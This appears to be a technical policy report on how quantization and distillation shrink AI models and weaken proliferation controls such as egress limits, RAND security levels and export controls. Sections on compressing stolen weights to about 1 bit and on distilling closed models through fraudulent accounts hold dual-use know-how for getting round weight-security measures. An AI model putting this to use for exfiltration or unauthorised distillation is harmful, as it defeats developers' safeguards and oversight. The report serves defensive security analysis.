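# How distillation and quantization change the control of AI proliferation

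## Model weights, their size, and the controls that depend on it

Quantization and distillation are two ways to make an AI model smaller. Quantization stores each number in the model with fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller model on the original's outputs until it can do much of the same work. Developers use both to cut the cost of running their models. Both also affect proliferation controls, which are measures meant to limit who can obtain or use dangerous AI capabilities. Several of these controls work only because a capable model is a large file, is expensive to make, or needs scarce hardware to run.

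### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" may become "un", "believe" and "able", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the average at about four tokens for every three English words.

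The model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, then the one after that. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve them. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the model influences another. The rest, such as biases, take up little space. RAND counts these as weights too, and people in the field mostly use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably.

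Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Running the finished model (inference) takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

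A computer stores each parameter as a string of bits. The average length of these strings is the model's bits per parameter, which is usually 16 for an uncompressed model.

Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send queries through an API, an interface to the developer's servers, and get text back. A model available only this way is called closed. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

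### What a copied file gives its holder

While a model sits behind an API, its developer can refuse requests, keep logs, suspend accounts and fix weaknesses. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. RAND names only two other things that a thief needs besides the weights. The first is computing power for inference, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The second is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture contains much less information than the weights, many employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

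Rebuilding the same model from scratch takes far more, because it requires the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the training compute. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

The safeguards inside the model also depend on keeping the weights secure. Access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", as Google DeepMind (2025) wrote when it added security recommendations to its own safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states that refusal training and output monitoring are effective only while the developer has secure possession of the weights.

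No one can recall a file once it has spread. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A stolen copy can still do everything it could on the day of the theft years later, although it falls behind as better models appear and its holder gets no later versions.

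### File size and transfer time

The size of the file follows from two numbers:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). The time needed to send them is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the speed of the line in bits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, 2 TB takes 16,000 seconds.

| Bits per parameter | File size, one trillion parameters | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
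|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) of 4×. This saves about three hours for an attacker with free use of a gigabit line, and two weeks for one who has to send the data at 10 megabits per second. Compression therefore matters most where something already slows outgoing data, such as an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time.

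In its analysis, RAND assumed that the weights of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) take up terabytes and will keep growing, and that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. It also warned that limiting how much data can leave may stop being viable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

It is less clear whether a thief needs the whole file. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, though the file must contain them all. RAND thought that part of such a model, say a quarter of the weights, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Both are assumptions, and the arithmetic above follows the second.

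### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Theft is the route that file size limits. The thief has to move the file over a network or on a drive, and a bigger file takes longer to move and is harder to hide. File size does nothing to prevent the thief from breaking in.

An imitator can train a student model on a closed model's answers to many questions, without needing the file that holds its weights. The imitator is limited by how many queries it can make and pay for before the developer steps in, and the size of the original model hardly matters. In 2024, RAND listed distillation as one way to attack a model, but the experts it consulted were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. According to USCC, Anthropic and OpenAI have since accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts and proxy services. The commission concluded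 in an April 2026 bulletin that the practice effectively circumvents US export controls on advanced chips.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so guarding a particular copy no longer has any value, as RAND points out. By the end of 2025, users of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Any control has to come before publication, in the decision whether to release the weights.

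Independent training is the slow route, and compute limits it. A newcomer needs chips, the money to run them, data and know-how. Know-how is the hardest of these to control because, unlike weights, it is not stored in a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that people can share some of it in a brief conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen.

One route can also lead to another. A developer can count the queries someone uses to distil its closed model, but once that person publishes the student's weights, others can run the student without sending the developer any queries.

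### Four meanings of "size"

People call a model large or small in at least four senses, and a different control depends on each. The examples below use a model with one trillion parameters.

| Size | Example | Control that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the file | 2 TB at 16 bits, 0.5 TB at 4 bits | Egress limits; checks on drives and other storage devices |
| Number of parameters | One trillion at any precision | Legal definitions that name a parameter count |
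| Memory needed to run the model | Somewhat more than the file size | Export controls on AI chips and their memory |
| Compute used to train it | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with 20 trillion tokens | Legal thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP |

The United States has used the number of parameters as a legal test. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with tens of billions of parameters. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, used that definition in its report on open models, but noted that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without any requirement about the number of parameters.

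Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its file size, because to answer at a useful speed the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory, plus some working space for each conversation. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory for this, which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. This hardware may be scarce or under export control, even though the file itself can be stored on a cheap disk for years.

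Model size and training compute diverge further in mixture-of-experts models. A trillion-parameter model that uses only 50 billion parameters for each token still takes up 2 TB at 16 bits and needs memory for all its parameters. But training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure in the table.

Quantization reduces a model's size in bytes and the memory needed to run it, but not its number of parameters or the compute already used to train it. Distillation trains a new model, the student, with fewer parameters, which also reduces bytes and memory. Training the student may take little compute, although it relies on all the compute used to train the original model, the teacher. According to USCC, the student usually remains less powerful than the teacher.

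### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of weight theft now takes its threat model from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorted attackers into five numbered classes by resources and skill. They then scored how feasible each attack was for each class, with the experts' help. A security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

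| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, an access log, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; a watch on every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | A few central stores; software that makes copying hard even for staff |
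| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

The recommended number of independent layers of defence doubles with each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 should stop operations that the leading states can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should also stop the handful of operations those states care about most. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

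The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary for threats, with a rough estimate of the measures needed to defend against each one.

Companies have adopted that vocabulary. In December 2025 METR found that 11 of the 12 published company safety policies covered the security of weights. Google DeepMind's policy at that time used levels in line with RAND's. It recommended level 2 for models that could give meaningful help with a biological or cyber attack, level 3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has raised the standard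 for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. However, the policy lets the company accept weaker security if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better.

Legislators and regulators ask for weight security in broader terms. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to adequate protection against theft and unauthorised release.

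Work on the top security level, SL5, has gone furthest. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted detailed requirements with engineers from the AI companies. The requirements are meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They call for a network with no outside connections and, inside it, "weight enclaves" whose physical bandwidth is too low for the weights to get out even if every other measure fails. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and have started with the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft also covers a model's outputs, because an adversary could use them for distillation.

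RAND itself has adapted the framework to know-how, with 44 ways of attack and five "insight security levels". The 2024 report left open how large the weights effectively are. RAND had advised defenders to plan for 4 bits per parameter whatever precision the model uses, since a thief could copy only that much and still get decent performance. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could go far below 4 bits.

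## Quantization: how few bits each parameter needs

RAND's planning figure of 4 bits per parameter is about the precision at which developers now release several of the largest open-weight models, with little sign of lost quality. Below 4 bits, the damage depends on the model's size, the quantization method, the task and how much retraining follows. Near 1 bit, the evidence that a model can still work comes from two small models.

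### Rounding to a grid

The simplest way to quantize a model is to round each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. The weights go in small blocks, often of 16 to 128, and each block has its own scale factor s, which sets the spacing of its grid. For a weight w, the file stores a small whole number q. The computer later multiplies q by s to get an approximate weight ŵ:

q = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

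ŵ = s × q

With b bits, q can range from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, or −8 to 7 at 4 bits. Some methods also store an offset for blocks whose weights are not centred on zero.

In a block of five weights, the scale s maps the largest weight, 0.70, to the top point of the grid. At 4 bits the top point is 7, so s is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, and the file stores the numbers 7, −3, 1, 0 and −5. At 3 bits the top point is 3, so s is 0.23. At 2 bits the top point is 1, so s is 0.70.

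| Original weight | Recovered at 4 bits | Recovered at 3 bits | Recovered at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.70 |

A single unusually large weight makes the grid too coarse for the other weights in its block. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit spacing would be 1.0, and the other four would be rounded to 0, 0, 0 and −1. Smaller blocks limit this damage, but each block must store its own scale factor. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and averages 4.5 bits. Both formats space their grid points more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

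### Methods that do better than plain rounding

Plain rounding keeps each weight close to its original value, while calibrated methods try to preserve the output of each layer, which determines the model's answers. They run a small set of sample texts through the trained model to see how it uses its weights. GPTQ quantizes the model layer by layer, adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the errors from those it has. AWQ finds the weights that most affect the output and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. SpQR keeps a small share of hard-to-round weights at higher precision.

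*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in over 800 evaluations. For the median model, going from 4 bits to 3 lowered performance by 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR.

Vector quantization rounds several weights at once. A program collects groups of, say, eight neighbouring weights from across the model and builds a codebook, a limited set of typical groups. The file stores the codebook once and, for each group, only the number of the nearest entry. A codebook of 65,536 entries needs a 16-bit number for each group of eight, or 2 bits per weight. A codebook of 256 entries needs an 8-bit number for each group, or 1 bit per weight. With larger groups, storage can fall below 1 bit per weight, which is impossible when rounding weights one at a time. Further codebooks can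 encode the error that the first one leaves.

Quantization-aware training lets a model adapt to the limited set of values its weights can take. The training program keeps a precise master copy of the weights. At each step it runs the model with rounded weights and measures the error in its answers. It then corrects the master copy as if the rounding had not happened, because rounding gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Over many steps the weights settle on values that work well once rounded. DeepSeek trained the expert weights of its V4 models this way, rounding a 32-bit master copy to 4 bits (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

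*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of method matters. It reports tests of a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 73% at 16 bits. At 3 bits, the model averaged 28% when GPTQ used sample texts from Wikipedia and 65% when it used worked mathematics problems. Quantization-aware training reached 68%. Each benchmark had only 30 to 100 questions, but the 37-point gap between the two GPTQ results is too large for the small number of questions to explain.

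Quantization-aware distillation uses the full-precision model as a teacher for its quantized copy. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model quantized to 4 bits with this method. At the model's highest setting, the quantized copy's scores on knowledge and scientific coding stayed within half a point of the original's, while its score on a test of computer terminal work fell from 22.2% to 20.1%.

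### What a model loses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

The table combines two sets of measurements. Zhou and colleagues applied GPTQ to models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and calculated how much of its above-chance performance each model kept. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter Meta Llama model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

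| Bits per parameter | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters: performance kept | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters: performance kept | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 101% | – | – |
| 4 | 98% | 71% | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 24.2% | 1.0% |

At 8 bits per parameter, the loss in performance is too small to notice. At 4 bits, it is a few percent for larger models and severe for the smallest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, shows the same pattern: a 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing in a common 4-bit format, while models with 3.7 and 0.9 billion parameters lost 6.9 and 5.3 points.

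Quantization to 3 bits harms some abilities more than others, and it harms small models much more than large ones. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 94% of its commonsense performance, 84% of its knowledge and 86% of its reasoning, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version kept 70%, 39% and 24%. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which 3-bit GPTQ lowered the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 by 14.5 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter version by only 2.

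Zhou and colleagues explain these differences by treating the original model's internal values as a signal and the rounding errors as noise. In decibels, the signal-to-noise ratio of a layer's output is M + S − N, where M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, S is the strength of the signal that a task produces, and N is how strongly the task brings out the errors. Removing bits lowers M. Two tasks run on the same compressed model have the same M but different S and N, so the model can still do well on common-sense tasks while failing at arithmetic. Errors also grow as they pass from layer to layer, though they grow less in larger models.

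Quantizing a model to 2 bits per parameter without retraining it usually ruins it, though not always. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 67.9% on MMLU at full precision, 64.8% at 3 bits and 42.8% at 2 bits, according to *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). Giving more bits to the more sensitive experts and fewer to the rest, while keeping the average at 2 bits, raised the score to 50.3%.

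### About 1 bit, with retraining

Brown and colleagues reached fewer bits per parameter by using vector quantization and then retraining the recovered model. They wanted to know how far a thief could compress a model, so they did not require it to stay small after decompression. Methods for everyday use have to keep the model compressed while it runs.

The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount in its original training data. The model scored 56.5% on MMLU before compression, 55.5% at 2.03 bits per parameter, 54.9% at 1.15 bits and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. AQLM, a strong vector quantization method made for everyday use, scored no better than guessing at 1.15 bits. A model with random weights also did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the surviving knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

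MMLU makes the result look better than it was. At 1.15 bits, the model's log loss on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third on average. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, dropping from 70.5% on MMLU to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and 48.5% at 1.5 bits. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of less retraining from the effect of size. Neither model was tested on long reasoning or agentic work, the abilities that suffer most at 3 bits.

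### Long reasoning, long inputs and agents

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and quantization tends to lengthen the chain. Lian and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model quantized with GPTQ wrote 4% more reasoning at 4 bits and 19% more at 3 bits, with almost no change in accuracy. With two other methods at 3 bits, it wrote 33% and 60% more and lost 6 and 10 points on reasoning tasks. The longer chains take extra computing time, which offsets part of the saving in storage.

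Quantizing a model to 4 bits reduces its accuracy more on long inputs than on short ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on long outputs. Accuracy fell by about 0.8% at 8 bits, but by as much as 59% on some tasks at 4 bits. The loss varied widely between models. With the same 4-bit method, Qwen-2.5 72B largely kept its accuracy on a task where Llama-3.1 70B lost 32%. Most published figures for quantized models come from tests on short texts, so they cannot rule out losses of this kind.

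Agents process long inputs and take many steps that depend on earlier ones. A typical task in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes. *NariQ* (2026) cites results in which a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solved at least as many of these tasks as the 16-bit original. A 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on AIME, a mathematics competition (96.9% against 97.7%), but fully solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. An added 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at each call would be enough to produce such a gap, because over 150 calls it would cut the success rate by more than a third.

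Lian and colleagues found a similar drop below 4 bits in a test of tool use over several turns. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored 55.9% at 16 bits, 54.1% at 4 bits and 47.3% at 3 bits, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.1%, 50.9% and 31.4%. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a Polish-language study of three models, found that tool use showed no steady decline from 8 bits to 3 and collapsed at 2.

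The evidence on 4-bit agents is more mixed than these scores suggest. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit agents in ten pairings of model and task and found no reliable difference in final scores, but argues that those scores miss damage that occurs during the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that coding agents can keep their accuracy at 4 bits while using tools differently and failing in different ways. An earlier study by Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026). Some models do lose performance at 4 bits, but much less than at 3 bits, and developers can train models to compensate.

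### Frontier-scale models released at 4 bits

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, which it had trained to work with expert weights in MXFP4. These weights make up over 90% of the parameters, and gpt-oss-120b fits in 60.8 GiB (65 GB), according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about ten times the size, and with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

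| Model | Parameters | File as released | Average bits per parameter | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 65 GB | 4.5 | 234 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 594 GB | About 4.7 | 2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 5.6 TB |

*Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives the file size for K2 Thinking, and TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the file size for K3. DeepSeek also uses 4 bits for the expert parameters of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro and 8 bits for most of the other parameters.

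Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that ordinary quantization often causes large drops in performance in models that reason at length. The company used quantization-aware training to avoid these drops, and ran all the published benchmarks at 4 bits. According to its *Kimi K3*, it trained K3 this way from the first stage after pretraining. K3, which is stored at 4.5 bits per parameter, scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This put it close to the best closed models of mid-2026 on long software tasks.

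These developers quantize some parts less than others, so the averages exceed 4.25 bits. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), gpt-oss and K2 Thinking both keep higher precision for the attention layers, the router that picks the experts, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. These parts are small but sensitive to quantization. In tests on a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) found that most of the loss from 4-bit weights came from layers holding only 2% to 3% of the weights. Quantizing the experts alone raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by at most 0.4%. Large mixture-of-experts models suit quantization well because nearly all their bytes are in the experts.

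Compression ratios also depend on the precision at which a model is released. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 shrinks a model 14×, but K3 starts at 4.5 bits, so going to 1.15 would shrink it only 4×. People do compress 4-bit releases further. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* offers versions from 544 GiB (4.5 bits) down to 219 GiB (1.8 bits), and the 3.2-bit version scored 77.3% on a coding benchmark.

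### Compression without any loss

Ordinary file compression restores every bit of the original, but it shrinks model weights by only about 20% to 30%. *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch at the internet company Cloudflare, explains why. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its exponent (its rough magnitude) and seven for the digits within that magnitude. The sign and digits look random and do not compress. The exponents are very predictable. In a typical layer, 16 of the 256 possible values cover over 99% of the weights, and an ideal code would need about 2.6 bits per exponent instead of eight.

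That puts the minimum at about 10.6 bits per weight, a reduction of a third. Cloudflare made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 22% smaller for distribution by compressing only its largest layers, and other researchers have shrunk whole models by about 30%. Quantization to 4 bits already removes most of the redundancy in the exponents, so compressing a quantized model shrinks it by a smaller percentage.

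### How small a file could get

Information theory sets a limit for an idealised case. Suppose that the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ², and that the file has R bits for each. Then no method, however clever, can recover the weights with an average squared error smaller than

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Each extra bit cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter.

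| Bits per weight (R) | Smallest possible error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 1.15 | 20% |
| 0.58 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 87% |

Setting every weight to the average, without storing any individual weights, gives an error of 100%, and an ideal method at 0.1 bits per weight does only slightly better. Brown and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits, a ratio of 160×, because they measured a very low error. But they measured absolute error, which looks low whenever the weights are small, and they did not run the compressed model on any task. Their results at 1.15 bits are far better evidence.

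Those results show that a model can keep much of its ability at a rate where the formula implies a large error in the weights. One reason is that real weights are not independent, because training leaves patterns across them that a codebook can exploit. Another is that a quantization method can push errors into directions that the model's inputs rarely use. The formula counts these errors in full, but they hardly change the output.

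Retraining avoids the bound in a different way, because the formula applies to recovering one particular set of weights. Many sets give nearly the same behaviour, and retraining only has to find one of them. Retraining also adds information from the training text, which does not have to be in the compressed file. Ability that is common in public text therefore takes little training to restore. Rare facts, or skills that came from private data, must still be in the file or be learned again from another source.

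### Knowledge per parameter

Another way to look for a lower limit on bits per parameter is to measure how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, trained models on invented biographies and counted the facts they could recall. The models stored up to about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Quantizing to 8 bits did not change this capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

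For a trillion parameters, the two estimates are 250 GB and 450 GB, compared with 2 TB for the file at 16 bits. They help explain why 4 bits per parameter is usually enough and why models start to degrade soon below that. A file with 1.15 bits per parameter cannot hold 2 bits of facts per parameter, so if Qwen2-1.5B still passed most of its exam at that rate, either it was not filled to capacity or it lost facts the exam did not test. Real models are probably some way below capacity, since Allen-Zhu and Li needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter and reached only 1 bit with 100.

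Capacity also affects how well future models will compress. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained over 465 small models and then quantized them. The damage from quantization grew with the amount of training data, shrank with the number of parameters and rose exponentially as they removed bits. Past a certain point, more training data made the quantized model worse. Their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact curve may not hold for frontier models.

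The measurements by Zhou and colleagues partly fit this finding. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion. At 3 bits with plain rounding, Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its performance, while Llama-2-7B kept 60%. With SpQR the two kept 88% and 89%, so a better method can make up for most of the difference. Very large models tend to have fewer training tokens per parameter than small ones, which should make them easier to compress. Qwen2-1.5B had over 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for the trillion-parameter example in the previous section.

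Quantization can also undo some safety work. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that knowledge developers have trained a model to forget can return when someone quantizes the model.

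## Distillation: how a smaller model acquires a larger one's abilities

Distillation can produce a student with a tenth or even a hundredth as many parameters as its teacher. This can save far more space than storing each parameter in fewer bits, but the student may match the teacher on some tasks and be much worse at others.

### The training step

In ordinary training, a model reads some text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text, and the program also moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For each token, the program tries to reduce this loss:

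loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln q(actual next token)) + λ × τ² × KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all possible tokens, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts.

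The temperature, τ, controls how flat the probabilities are in the second part. A model first gives each token a score z, which it turns into a probability:

p(token) = exp(z ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z ÷ τ) over all tokens

At temperature τ = 1, these are the model's normal probabilities, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more weight. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent loss with a small extra term that keeps training stable.

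Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens and the training text is "The cat sat on the mat". The last two columns show how strongly each part of the loss pushes a token's score up or down at τ = 1.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the ordinary loss | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | 50% | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| sofa | 36% | 25% | −0.25 | +0.11 |
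| moon | 4% | 25% | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The ordinary loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69 and the KL divergence is 0.17, so an equal mix (λ = 0.5) gives a loss of 0.43. The ordinary loss lowers the probabilities of "sofa" and "moon" equally, because neither is the next word in this sentence. The teacher's probabilities raise the probability of "sofa", since cats often sit on sofas. Without a teacher, the student would need many more sentences to learn that association. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities would be 49%, 38% and 13%.

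Developers now often use a simpler loss. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, and training without the ordinary loss worked about as well as the best mix. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, found that the KL divergence alone worked better than a mix. For reasoning models, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that students still trained well at τ = 1 when the loss excluded tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability.

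### Training on text alone, and on-policy distillation

This loss requires the teacher's probabilities, but outsiders can usually get only its text. They can still collect many of the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them with the ordinary loss. Each token in those answers is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. In the example, the teacher would write "mat" about 60 times in 100 and "sofa" about 36 times, so a student trained on enough samples would approach the same probabilities. The research group Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on the probabilities, while DeepSeek and many others also use it for training on text.

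Both approaches can leave the student poorly prepared for its own mistakes. In use, the student has to continue text it wrote itself, and one error can lead it into a situation that never came up in the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation deals with this by training on the student's own writing. The student answers a question, the teacher computes its probabilities at each point in that answer, and the program adjusts the student. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for an answer of N tokens as:

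loss = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of D(p, q) over the answer's tokens

D can be any measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. A common choice is reverse KL, which swaps p and q and so heavily penalises a student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. A version that needs less compute grades only the token the student wrote, using ln p − ln q. In the example, "moon" would get −1.8 and "sofa" +0.4. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained this way by seven specialist teachers, each grading answers in its own field.

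An outsider can rarely use on-policy distillation on a closed model, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student generated. Developers use it widely on models they control. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. Developers sometimes train several specialist models and then distil them into one model of the same size.

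### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 800,000 samples of R1's output and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on that text alone. The table gives their scores on AIME 2024, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

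| Student | Times smaller than R1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 447× | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 96× | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84× | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 48× | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 21× | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 10× | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

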